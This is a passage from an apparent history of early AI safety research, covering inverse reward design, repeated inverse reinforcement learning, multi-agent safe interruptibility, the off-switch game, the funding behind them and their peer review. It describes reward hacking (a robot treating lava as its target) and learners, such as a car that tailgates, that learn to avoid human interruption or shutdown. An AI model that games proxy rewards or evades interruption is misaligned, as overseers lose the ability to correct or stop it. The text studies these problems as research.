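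The larger β is, the better the robot thinks she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the intended weights:

P(w* = w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w)

The probability of w is its prior probability multiplied by a measure of how well the proxy's behaviour in training would have scored under w, compared with the behaviour that other proxies would have produced. Z̃(w) provides the comparison by summing the same exponential over all the proxies she could have written.

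### The lava example in numbers

Suppose the training map has two equally long routes, one over dirt only and one that crosses two cells of grass. Half of the possible proxies send the robot along one route and half along the other, and β is 1. Alice's proxy sends it over the dirt. She would choose such a proxy with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%, if grass is really worth −1 per cell, and with probability 12% if it is worth +1. A robot that initially thought both values equally likely would now assign a probability of 88% to −1.

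No route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava total is zero in φ̃ and for every other proxy. The lava weight is therefore always multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the result. Receiving the proxy doesn't change what the robot believes about lava.

Suppose the agent believes a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and each move subtracts 1 from the total reward. On a new map, the direct route takes four moves and crosses one lava cell, while a detour over dirt takes eight.

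| Route | Lava −10 | Lava 0 | Lava +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −14 | −4 | 6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes the proxy literally gives lava a weight of 0 and drives through it. A robot that maximises average reward does the same. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" had proved that maximising the average is best for a robot with nothing more to learn, but how well this works depends on the prior, which here contains no knowledge of lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot sample weights from its posterior and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward, which is the detour.

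The drawback of this caution is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even when the strange cell is worth +10. The paper acknowledges that the robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

Unlike averaging, worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose the robot measures both routes relative to the direct one. The direct route then scores 0 in all three cases, and the detour scores 6, −4 and −14. The detour now has the lower worst-case score, so the robot drives into the lava, even though the gap between the routes in each case hasn't changed. The researchers tried three reference points, and the average feature totals from training worked best. Training contained no lava, so with this choice the robot takes the detour.

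### Tests in Lavaland

Calculating Z̃(w) exactly is intractable because the robot would have to solve a planning problem for every proxy Alice might have written. The paper offers two approximations. The robot can use a random sample of proxies, or it can compare the proxy's behaviour with all possible paths instead. The second method turns the problem into ordinary IRL. The robot works out how it would have behaved in training under the proxy, then applies IRL as if it had observed β demonstrations of that behaviour.

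The researchers tested both on grid maps called Lavaland and measured how often the robot entered a lava cell. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. Another version modelled reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward in a way the designer did not intend. Two sensors always agreed during training, but on the test maps lava gave the same reading as grass on the first sensor and the same reading as the target on the second. A robot whose proxy reward relied on the second sensor could treat lava as its target. The robot that used inverse reward design took into account that weights on the first sensor would have worked just as well in training, so it went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

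Two harder versions had no lava indicator. The robot saw 50 numbers for each cell, and lava produced a different pattern from dirt or grass. In one of these versions, the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains. Many sets of weights fit those examples but gave lava different rewards, so the robot still had reason to avoid it.

Both approximations did substantially better than taking the proxy literally. All the methods had much more trouble in the last version, where a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and the proxy used only those labels. If the classifier mistook even one lava cell for the target, the robot that took the proxy literally would head for it.

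These results bear on Russell's point about ignored variables. A robot that uses inverse reward design can recognise that a variable played no part in training and avoid taking risks with it, but only if its features can represent the variable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the example of terrain encoded as red, green and blue values. Probably no weighted sum of these three values expresses what Alice wants, so the correct reward function would not be among the robot's hypotheses. The method also assumes that designers' errors are random rather than systematic, and no human designer took part in the tests.

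The researchers expected the key next step to be asking the designer follow-up questions, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) pursued this. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) let the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment and combined the proxies into one posterior. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), which used simulated driving, the system proposed new environments for the designer to consider. Planning inside the inference was still slow, so the system's developers used a shortcut.

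### One person, many tasks

A person's behaviour in a single task is always consistent with more than one reward function, as in the example of the walk around the puddle. Cooperative IRL does not remove this ambiguity, because the human and the robot share only one environment. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that serves the same person across a series of tasks.

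In each task, the agent should maximise θ* + R. It knows R, the reward for that task, such as parallel parking, but has to learn θ*, which represents what the human cares about in every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. An agent that maximised only R might park perfectly but block in other cars.

Amin and colleagues first worked out how much anyone could learn about θ*. Adding the same constant to the reward of every state never changes which policies are best. Any other difference between two reward functions leads to different behaviour in some task. The agent can therefore set one state's reward to zero and, with the right tasks, learn the rewards of all the others.

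If the agent may choose the tasks, it can do this by binary search. It sets up an environment in which the person can stay in her present state forever or move to the reference state. She stays if θ* + R is positive in her present state. Suppose her present state is worth −0.3 to her, and the agent knows only that the value lies between −1 and 1. With R = 0 she leaves, so the value is at most 0. With R = 0.5 she stays, so it is at least −0.5. With R = 0.25 she leaves again, so it is between −0.5 and −0.25.

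Seven such tasks determine the value to within 0.01. Her policy covers every state, so each task narrows the range for all states at once, and seven are enough for any number of states. In general, the number of tasks grows only as log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. Amin and colleagues called the freedom to choose any task a strong assumption.

### A limit on the number of surprises

In the more realistic setting, tasks arrive in any order, and an adversary may choose them. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the proposed policy is worse than the best one by more than ε, the person is surprised and shows the agent what she would have done. Otherwise she does nothing.

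The agent encloses the values of θ* that are still possible in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in d dimensions, where d is the number of features, or the number of states minus one if each state has its own reward. It acts as if θ* were at the centre. When its behaviour surprises the human, it learns that her policy is better than its own under θ*. Its own policy was at least as good under the value at the centre, so the values that fit this all lie on one side of a flat cut through the centre. The agent discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around the half that remains.

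Each cut removes a guaranteed share of the volume, at least 15% with two features and 4% with ten. But no cut ever removes a value within ε/2 of the true one, so the shrinking has to end. This limits the total number of surprises to

2d(d + 1) ln(4√d / ε)

which is of order d² log(d/ε). With ten features and ε = 0.01, the agent will surprise her at most 1,571 times, even if it serves her in millions of tasks.

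Amin and colleagues proved that for any algorithm, some sequence of tasks causes on the order of d log(1/ε) surprises. In the proof, an adversary asks about one feature at a time and sets R so that the agent has roughly an even chance of being wrong. The human's answer then halves the range for that feature only. For ten features and ε = 0.01, the proof guarantees an average of at least 12 surprises, far below 1,571.

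An agent can stop surprising a person without having learned θ*. If it faces the same task every day, for example, it only has to copy that person's first demonstration. It has learned θ* only when no possible task could cause it to make another mistake.

The bound also assumes that the human demonstrates a complete policy. In practice she would show a single run, whose outcome may depend partly on luck. Amin and colleagues therefore had her check each of the agent's actions and take over from the state where it went wrong, because a demonstration from the beginning might never reach that state. The agent waits for a batch of corrections before making each cut, and this wait multiplies the bound by a factor of order 1/ε², which is 10,000 for ε = 0.01.

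The number of surprises is only part of what matters for safety. The count treats a mistake with a loss slightly above ε the same as a disaster. In the version with single runs, the agent has already taken the bad action when the human corrects it.

Amin and colleagues suggested combining their approach with cooperative IRL, so that a person could actively teach across many tasks. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (2019) adapted the ellipsoid method to rewards that depend on a known context. Later researchers also improved the bounds for a closely related problem that measures the learner's total loss instead of counting surprises. According to *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (2026), a method by Gollapudi and colleagues limited that loss to order d ln T over T rounds. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) credits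 Dewasurendra with an upper bound of order d for any number of rounds and a lower bound of the same order.

### Two cars on a narrow road

El Mhamdi and colleagues, most of them at the Swiss university EPFL, showed why Orseau and Armstrong's solution for a single learner can fail when several agents learn together.

Adam and Bob ride in self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking, with Adam in front. Each car earns reward for reaching its destination quickly and loses some for getting too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't when Bob's car is right behind him because he fears a collision. Bob's car learns that tailgating prevents the braking, so it tailgates despite the small penalty. Adam still has full control of his car, but he will be too afraid to brake if the road turns snowy.

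Making each car safely interruptible on its own does not help. Bob never interrupts his car, so its algorithm has no interruptions to ignore, and Adam's braking looks to it like ordinary traffic. A malicious Adam could exploit this by timing his interruptions to teach Bob's car a dangerous habit.

The 2016 definition also lacks a fixed standard of comparison when there are several learners. It requires a learner to approach the best policy for the uninterrupted task, but that policy depends on what the other learners do, and their behavior may never stabilize, even in simple games without interruptions.

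El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore defined **dynamic safe interruptibility** in terms of single learning steps. As before, θ is the probability that an agent obeys an interruption. The definition has two conditions:

1. θ can rise towards 1 while the agents still try every combination of actions in every state infinitely often.
2. Given the agents' current value estimates, the state and the action, the distribution of each agent's next estimates does not depend on θ.

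In symbols, the second condition is

P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s, a, θ) = P(Q_{t+1} | Q_t, s, a)

where Q_t includes the estimates of all the agents. An interruption may change which experiences an agent has, but not what it learns from a given experience. Q-learning's update rule has this property for a single agent, but Sarsa's does not.

The first condition is harder to meet with more agents, because in the worst case they all have to explore and ignore their buttons at the same time. The slow logarithmic schedule from 2016 still works, but the other schedule in the paper rises too fast as printed. With two agents, the chance of exploring and the chance of ignoring the button each fall as 1/√n over n visits to a state. The chance that both agents explore and ignore their buttons at once is then proportional to 1/n². These chances add up to a finite number, so the first condition isn't met. Using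 fourth roots instead of square roots would restore the guarantee.

### What each learner can see

Whether the second condition holds depends on what the agents observe. **Joint-action learners** see what every agent did and keep an estimate for each combination of actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that these learners are dynamically safely interruptible if they explore enough and use an update rule like that of Q-learning. The proof relies on the fact that a given combination of actions leads to the same outcomes whether or not somebody forced one of them. The drawback is the size of the table of estimates, since five cars with four actions each have 1,024 combinations in every state.

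**Independent learners** keep estimates only for their own actions, so each of those cars needs just four per state. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved a negative result for these learners, using a game in which two agents, a and b, each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 point if they match. If b prefers 0 and plays it 90% of the time, allowing for exploration, then playing 0 is worth 0.9 to a and playing 1 is worth 0.1. If an operator keeps trying to force b to play 1, with θ = 0.9, then b plays 0 only when it ignores the operator and then chooses 0, which happens 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. Agent a observes only its own actions and rewards, so it learns that 0 is worth 0.09 and 1 is worth 0.91, which means that interruptions to b have reversed a's preference.

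The proposed fix is to send every agent a signal after each step showing whether any agent was interrupted. The agents then delete the interrupted steps from their data. b again plays 0 in 90% of the remaining steps, and a's estimates return to 0.9 and 0.1.

El Mhamdi and colleagues cite the earlier example in which deleting interrupted episodes biased the learner, and explain why their method avoids this bias. The decision to interrupt a step comes before its outcome and does not depend on it, and the agents delete only that step, so they are no more likely to delete bad outcomes than good ones. The method can waste a lot of data, though. If operators try to interrupt both agents at every step with θ = 0.9, the agents keep only 1% of the steps.

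With this fix, Bob's car must receive a signal when Adam has taken over. The paper concludes that it may be impossible to make agents safely interruptible if they don't communicate at all, so carmakers would need common rules for such signals.

The new definition is weaker than the old one because it protects each step of learning but doesn't guarantee that the agents end up with a good policy. Where a game has several stable outcomes, interruptions can still push the agents towards one of them by making some situations more common. The proofs cover agents that store their estimates in a table, and the paper has no experiments. El Mhamdi and colleagues left neural networks to later work, warning that a network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into. They suggested training more often on experiences from long after the last interruption.

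## The grants and institutions behind the papers, 2015 to 2017

Most of these papers came from small groups in Berkeley, Oxford, London, Canberra and San Francisco, whose members often worked together. Some of their money came from donors worried about advanced AI, and some from the agencies and companies that fund ordinary computer science. The papers' acknowledgements are the main evidence of who supported each one.

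### The Future of Life Institute's grants

In January 2015, the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI robust and beneficial. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. Elon Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research grants, most of it for technical work on AI (CSER, 2015).

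Nearly 300 teams applied, according to Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). In July 2015, the institute chose 37 of them to share about $7 million over up to three years, an average of roughly $190,000 each. The largest award was about $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015).

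Musk's donation covered $6 million of this round. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation created by the foundation Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because its staff thought the institute would otherwise have to reject strong proposals. Musk had also required the institute to spend his money at a rate of $2 million a year for three years. A one-year project could use only the first year's money, so without the extra grant, every short project would have left some of the later money unspent.

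Several winners wrote papers that later reached main tracks. Stuart Russell received about $340,000. Owain Evans, of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, received $227,212 to develop algorithms that infer people's preferences without assuming that they plan perfectly. *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016) lists the AAAI paper on biased choices as the project's first publication. Paul Christiano led another funded project on learning what people value, and Benya Fallenstein led one at MIRI on aligning superintelligent systems with human interests. At one of the institute's workshops, Percy Liang presented his and Steinhardt's method for estimating error (Liang, Steinhardt and Khani, 2016, *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*).

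The grants also went to leaders in mainstream AI research. Tom Dietterich was president of the association that runs the AAAI conference, Manuela Veloso was one of its past presidents, and Francesca Rossi was president of IJCAI.

Deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the funded projects. Open Philanthropy suspected small budgets were partly why. The institute had told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two rounds. The best-known safety paper to use deep learning in these years, on human preferences, came mostly from researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind.

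### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, 2016) announced on 29 August 2016 that Open Philanthropy had awarded $5,555,550 over five years for the center's launch at UC Berkeley. Russell led the center. Its founding investigators and collaborators included Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, his co-authors on cooperative IRL and the off-switch game, and Satinder Singh of the University of Michigan, who later co-wrote the paper on repeated inverse reinforcement learning.

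The grant came to about $1.1 million a year, while Russell thought the centre could spend between $1.5 million and $2 million in its first year. He already had the $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, about $280,000 from DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, and about $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. But he had committed most of this money or soon would, and Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce the centre without substantial new funding. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait, because competition for those grants was strong and the result was months away.

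Open Philanthropy's staff hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to enter the field and establish safety work as part of machine learning. They estimated a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of their technical advisers. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2021 with $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

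### Ordinary research money

The safety donors were rarely the only supporters. The table covers nine of the papers.

| Paper | Where the authors worked | Support they acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, biased choices | Oxford, Stanford | Future of Life Institute, US Office of Naval Research, DARPA |
| Orseau and Armstrong, interruption | DeepMind, Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI | Alexander Tamas |
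| Leike and colleagues, grain of truth | Australian National University, MIRI | No funder |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, cooperative IRL | Berkeley | Future of Life Institute, CHAI, DARPA, Berkeley Deep Drive, NSF |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, off-switch game | Berkeley, OpenAI | Future of Life Institute, CHAI, Open Philanthropy, Berkeley Deep Drive, NSF |
| Milli and colleagues, obedience | Berkeley | No funder |
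| Everitt and colleagues, corrupted reward | Australian National University, DeepMind | Australian Research Council |
| Christiano and colleagues, human preferences | Mostly OpenAI and DeepMind | OpenAI, DeepMind |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, inverse reward design | Berkeley | Future of Life Institute, CHAI, Open Philanthropy, US Air Force, NSF |

All four papers that acknowledge the Future of Life Institute also had support from at least one US government agency. For cooperative IRL, the DARPA money came partly from a programme called Simplifying Complexity in Scientific Discovery, whose title suggests no connection to AI safety. The paper also had support from Berkeley Deep Drive, an industry-backed university centre for research on self-driving cars. Dylan Hadfield-Menell held an NSF graduate fellowship, which supports a student rather than a project.

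Some of this ordinary funding was older than the safety grants. The award numbers in the paper by Evans and colleagues suggest that its navy and DARPA grants date from 2013 and 2014. Those grants supported Evans's two co-authors, both at Stanford, and the Future of Life Institute's grant supported all three researchers.

Orseau and Armstrong thanked Alexander Tamas, an investor. Pickles reported in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer* that Armstrong held the Alexander Tamas Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning.

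### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The largest grant of the period went to OpenAI, a laboratory that was then a non-profit. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years, more than five times its grant for CHAI. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a broader partnership. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and was to oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member.

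The money was for general support, so it can't be traced to a particular paper. Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from the partnership than from the money, and noted that OpenAI had significant income from other sources. Open Philanthropy's staff thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two laboratories best placed to influence the development of advanced AI. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage alignment research where there was promising work to do.

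The people involved knew each other well. Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both helped write the paper on human preferences, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy, which disclosed that they lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Two years earlier, Amodei had helped Open Philanthropy review first-round applications for the Future of Life Institute's grants.

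### Collaborations between institutions

Safety organisations and laboratories began writing papers together in these years. MIRI (2016) described the interruptibility paper as a collaboration between Orseau at DeepMind and Armstrong, who belonged to both the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI. In an announcement by the Future of Humanity Institute, Orseau called it one of the first steps towards AI safety research and said he had "no doubt" that the two organisations would work together again.

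Jan Leike finished his doctorate at the Australian National University in 2016, and Evans later listed him in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners* as a collaborator at both DeepMind and Oxford. Leike and Evans wrote a workshop paper with David Krueger and John Salvatier on an agent that incurs a penalty each time it observes its reward. The agent has to decide when a person's feedback is worth the penalty, a problem that Leike and Christiano's group also faced when choosing which clips to show people.

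That group also came from different institutions. Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI, while Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at its competitor DeepMind. The group thanked both laboratories for encouraging the collaboration, and thanked Orseau, Krakovna and Evans for reading drafts.

The Australian National University's link with DeepMind was partly personal. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had been a doctoral student of Marcus Hutter, and both co-wrote the paper on corrupted reward with Hutter's student Tom Everitt. Hutter's group also had contact with MIRI. In 2016 the group released a paper based on results from a MIRIx workshop, one of the local meetings that MIRI supported.

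### MIRI's 2016 colloquium

MIRI brought several of these groups together at its Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI, which ran in Berkeley from 27 May to 17 June 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute took part. One of the four workshops, on 11 and 12 June, was about how to specify preferences for a machine that may pursue its goal in unexpected ways. Evans participated.

Hadfield-Menell presented the off-switch work at the colloquium, more than a year before IJCAI published it. His slides, titled *The Off Switch*, begin with Sarah, an imaginary AI researcher who sees no need to worry because people can just turn off a troublesome system. He then quotes the definition of corrigibility from the 2015 workshop paper by Soares and colleagues. A corrigible system must tolerate shutdown, not deceive its programmers, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserve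 people's ability to correct it even when it builds new systems.

Hadfield-Menell added his own requirement that the robot be "functional", meaning it should not simply switch itself off. He argued in his slides that with almost any fixed reward, a robot in this situation would be either useless or dangerous. The published paper kept the problem and his proposed solution, a robot that is unsure of its reward, but examined them in a single decision.

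Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about its research. Open Philanthropy's staff doubted the value of MIRI's approach compared with other directions and found the technical quality of the work hard to judge. Even so, in 2017 they gave MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years.

### Safety researchers and established AI researchers

Four authors in the table worked at organisations that had focused on long-term risk before 2015: Armstrong and Evans at the Future of Humanity Institute, and Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor at MIRI. Of the four, only Evans was the first author of one of the nine papers. The other first authors worked at universities, DeepMind or OpenAI.

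Russell, Abbeel, Hutter and Noah Goodman, Evans's co-author at Stanford, were established researchers in ordinary AI or cognitive science. Russell co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook. Hadfield-Menell and Everitt were doctoral students, as was Leike when he worked on the grain-of-truth paper.

A researcher's employer is only a rough guide to their motives. Open Philanthropy considered Russell more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority it knew of. Christiano worked at OpenAI by 2017, but in 2015 he, Fallenstein and Taylor had written a MIRI technical report on reflective oracles, which the grain-of-truth paper built on.

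### Whether the grants made a difference

Acknowledgements don't give the size of each contribution, and no grant page or paper shows whether the authors would have done the same work without the money, though the dates rule out some simple explanations.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thanked CHAI in the papers on cooperative IRL and the off switch, but the centre opened more than two months after the colloquium ended. Hadfield-Menell's slides from the colloquium already cite a preprint of the cooperative IRL paper and contain the three main theoretical results of the off-switch paper. CHAI's launch grant may have paid for revisions, experiments and later papers, but both ideas predate it. Russell's grant from the Future of Life Institute came early enough to have helped with both.

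The Future of Humanity Institute received $1,995,425 in March 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). Orseau and Armstrong had presented their paper nine months earlier.

It is less clear whether Evans's paper depended on the grant. AAAI accepted it in the autumn of 2015, when most of the projects funded by the Future of Life Institute had only just begun. He and his co-authors may have done much of the work before the money arrived, or they may have started it because they expected the grant.

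Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the 37 projects would have found money elsewhere, but doubted that most would have. The evidence that funding made a difference is stronger for CHAI, because Russell had no plan to announce the centre without a large new grant.

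## How the authors presented the work and what the reviewers answered

Donors who worried about advanced AI had paid for part of this work, but reviewers were not supposed to know who the authors or their funders were, so they had to judge a paper's purpose from its text. Some authors wrote about machines more intelligent than people in their first paragraph, while others wrote about choosing photos for a social network. In the public reviews, all from NIPS, reviewers wrote mostly about proofs, assumptions and missing experiments, and hardly responded to either kind of opening.

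### First paragraphs

"The Off-Switch Game" states the long-term worry most openly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues begin with "150-plus years of debate" about misbehaving AI, then quote the radio talk in which Turing asked where people would be if a machine could think more intelligently than they do. Turing expected that even if people could turn off the power, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that switching off an advanced system may be no easier than beating AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, at Go. They introduce the game's two players, a human and a robot, with a remark in brackets that these could, at the extreme, represent the human race and all AI systems together.

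Much of the debate that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to settle had taken place outside the research literature. Their references include a 2015 Tech Insider article on the views of Facebook's AI expert and a public debate on whether superintelligent computers threaten humanity. They did not tone down the Turing opening for IJCAI; their preprint of November 2016 had the same one.

The same four researchers were more reserved in "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", although they wrote the two papers only months apart. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues open with a 1960 warning by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people who cannot interfere with a machine had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. Their examples are King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched would turn to gold also applied to his food, and a vacuum robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt,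 so it dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. They mention Bostrom only in half a sentence, about "long-term implications for the future of AI and its relationship to humanity". The other half is about the short-term use of alignment in designing AI systems, and the next sentence is about self-driving cars and personal assistants.

Christiano and colleagues begin with the need to "communicate complex goals" to reinforcement learning (RL) systems. They point out that RL had done well mainly where someone could specify the reward, and that removing this limit would extend the reach of machine learning. In one sentence they connect the difficulty to concerns about misalignment, citing Bostrom, Russell and a 2016 paper by Amodei and others. In the next they say that communicating our real objectives would be a significant step towards addressing those concerns.

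Orseau and Armstrong mention superintelligence once, but newspapers emphasized it much more and described their work as Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. El Mhamdi and colleagues called this description misleading, because anyone can install a kill switch and the hard part is training an agent that does not learn to avoid it. Their own first sentence is about artificial general intelligence, and they present reinforcement learning as perhaps the closest available tool for reasoning about such a system, but within a few paragraphs they turn to the example of Adam and Bob's cars.

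A safety donor supported Evans and colleagues, though a reader of their paper would have had trouble guessing it. They open by asking which posts or photos a website should show a user, and which jobs a person would find rewarding. In the slides for their AAAI talk, they gave a wider range of motives, including scientific ones, such as measuring how people value work against leisure, and commercial ones, such as recommending films or dates. They also named a "long-term goal" of systems that understand people's preferences better and so can help more with high-stakes decisions in novel circumstances. They left this goal out of the paper's opening but presented it openly at the conference. Even in the slides, they discussed how such systems could help people rather than the dangers they might pose.

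Satinder Singh gave a talk titled "Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning for AI Safety", while the NIPS paper he wrote with Amin and colleagues is called "Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning". The shorter title alone doesn't show that they were hiding anything. They mention AI safety or unsafe AI three times in the abstract of their May 2017 preprint. They also give readers with no interest in safety a reason to continue, describing the results as "of independent interest" for the old IRL question of how far anyone can identify a reward function from behaviour.

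The papers often gave a second reason for the work besides long-term safety. A reviewer who rejected Bostrom's arguments could still want better personal assistants, more uses for deep RL or an answer to a known puzzle.

### Worries as standard problems

The papers' openings are short. The rest of each paper addresses a problem that specialists already knew how to judge.

| Paper | Worry | Standard problem | What a reviewer could check |
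|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and Armstrong | A machine learns to avoid being stopped | Off-policy learning | Whether interruptions change what an algorithm converges to |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, cooperative IRL | A machine pursues the wrong objective | A cooperative game with private information | Whether the game reduces to a POMDP |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, off-switch game | A machine disables its switch | The value of information | Whether the incentive to wait is positive |
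| Christiano and colleagues | People can't supervise everything a machine does | Learning from few labels | What score an agent reaches with a given number of answers |

Orseau and Armstrong placed the override inside the agent, which made shutdown a question about off-policy learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues later borrowed the term "Byzantine" from distributed computing, where it describes a component that may behave in any way, including maliciously. They treated the operator as the Byzantine party and defined a safely interruptible agent as one that can learn despite the worst possible interruptions. Specialists in fault tolerance would recognise this problem.

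Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offered cooperative IRL as a formal definition of value alignment. A pair of policies is better aligned if it earns more of the human's reward, so a reviewer can compare two pairs without an opinion about the future of humanity. They also tied the problem to economics, citing Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B" and a 1991 result by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. The 1991 result is that when some tasks in a job are easier to measure than others, the employer should weaken the incentives for those tasks, because otherwise the employee will neglect the rest. This is close to Russell's point about machines and ignored variables.

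In the off-switch paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues presented their result as a "useful generalization of the classical AI paradigm of rational agents". Textbook agents act on the average reward, which works only if they can't learn more about the reward. A person reaching for the off switch gives them a chance to learn more. So the authors could tell readers who had never worried about shutdown that the standard theory had left out a case.

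Christiano and colleagues set out to make human oversight less expensive. In their formal set-up, a "human overseer" compares clips, and they wanted to cut the amount of feedback she has to give by several orders of magnitude. They listed four requirements for a solution. It should work where people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, let non-experts teach the system, scale to large problems, and use little feedback. None of the four concerns whether the overseer can be fooled, which matters at least as much for safety as the cost of her feedback.

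Restating the original worry in technical terms made the work checkable, but each restatement left part of the worry out. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" assumes a robot whose only aim is to maximize the human's reward, and leaves open how to build one. A reviewer could confirm every theorem and still learn little about whether Turing was right to be anxious.

### Subject keywords

NIPS listed the cooperative IRL paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues under ranking and preference learning, game theory and econometrics, and active learning. IJCAI listed their off-switch paper under agent theories and models, coordination and cooperation, and cooperative games, all within agent-based and multi-agent systems. The keywords on the paper by Evans and colleagues are Bayesian learning, cognitive biases and preference inference.

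None of these nine terms refers to safety, risk or alignment. Authors often have to choose keywords from a conference's fixed list, which may have had no such entry. Conferences also commonly use subject areas to match papers with reviewers. If this conference used these keywords that way, the off-switch paper would have gone to people who study cooperative games.

### A remark from 2021

In a June 2021 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Hadfield-Menell about the limits on people's ability to communicate their goals to a machine deliberately, and said he hadn't got this from the cooperative IRL paper. Hadfield-Menell replied that it was probably part of the motivation, and "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015".

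The limits he then described sound harmless. People can convey only so much about what they want at any moment, and designers can't control how people behave. The earlier part of his answer, about representing human goals for "future increasingly advanced systems", makes it clearer what a reviewer might have objected to. He said there that in this game "we are the humans". On that reading, the two-player game is a simplified model of humanity's position, without the many people, changing goals and very incomplete information.

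His remark is good evidence of what one author believed about reviewers, but weaker evidence of what reviewers thought. He made it about six years later and qualified it with "probably", and NIPS reviewed the paper in 2016, not 2015. The off-switch paper contains nearly the same thought, in the parenthesis about the human race and all AI systems, and IJCAI accepted that paper in 2017. He may have been right about reviewers in 2015 and their attitudes then changed, or they may always have been more tolerant than he expected.

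### Reviews of the 2016 papers

NIPS published the reviews of the papers it accepted, including four reviews of Cooperative IRL, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. All four reviewers described themselves as confident, which on the form meant that they had read everything and understood it reasonably well. Their comments are less enthusiastic than the paper's later reputation would suggest.

The first reviewer thought the work novel but unconvincing without real data. The second, whose opinion was "quite mixed", liked the general framework and found the theory straightforward and the proofs somewhat hand-wavy. This reviewer thought it strange that the human knows the probability distribution her own preferences come from, and suggested treating it as the robot's prior belief. The reviewer also asked whether instructive demonstrations had done better only because the robot saw a single path.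 The question is fair, because an expert who could start from several places would also show the robot more of the grid.

The third reviewer thought that the theory was not especially deep and that the paper's value depended on whether the model fitted important real situations. The draft had no example until page 6. The reviewer asked for one much earlier, and for more on King Midas, "since not all readers might be familiar". In a later version, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tell the story of the robot and the coffee in the introduction, perhaps in response, but they still give King Midas only a clause.

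The fourth reviewer had the most serious objections, doubting both the novelty and the technical quality. This reviewer did not accept the proof of Theorem 3 and thought the proof of Theorem 1 was either wrong or unclear. In the proof of Theorem 1, the robot simulates the imaginary coordinator, and the reviewer objected that the coordinator also has to choose a rule for the human. But the coordinator uses only information that both players have, so the robot can work out the coordinator's whole decision and then carry out its own part. The paper was still accepted, which fits a procedure where area chairs decided after a rebuttal and a discussion.

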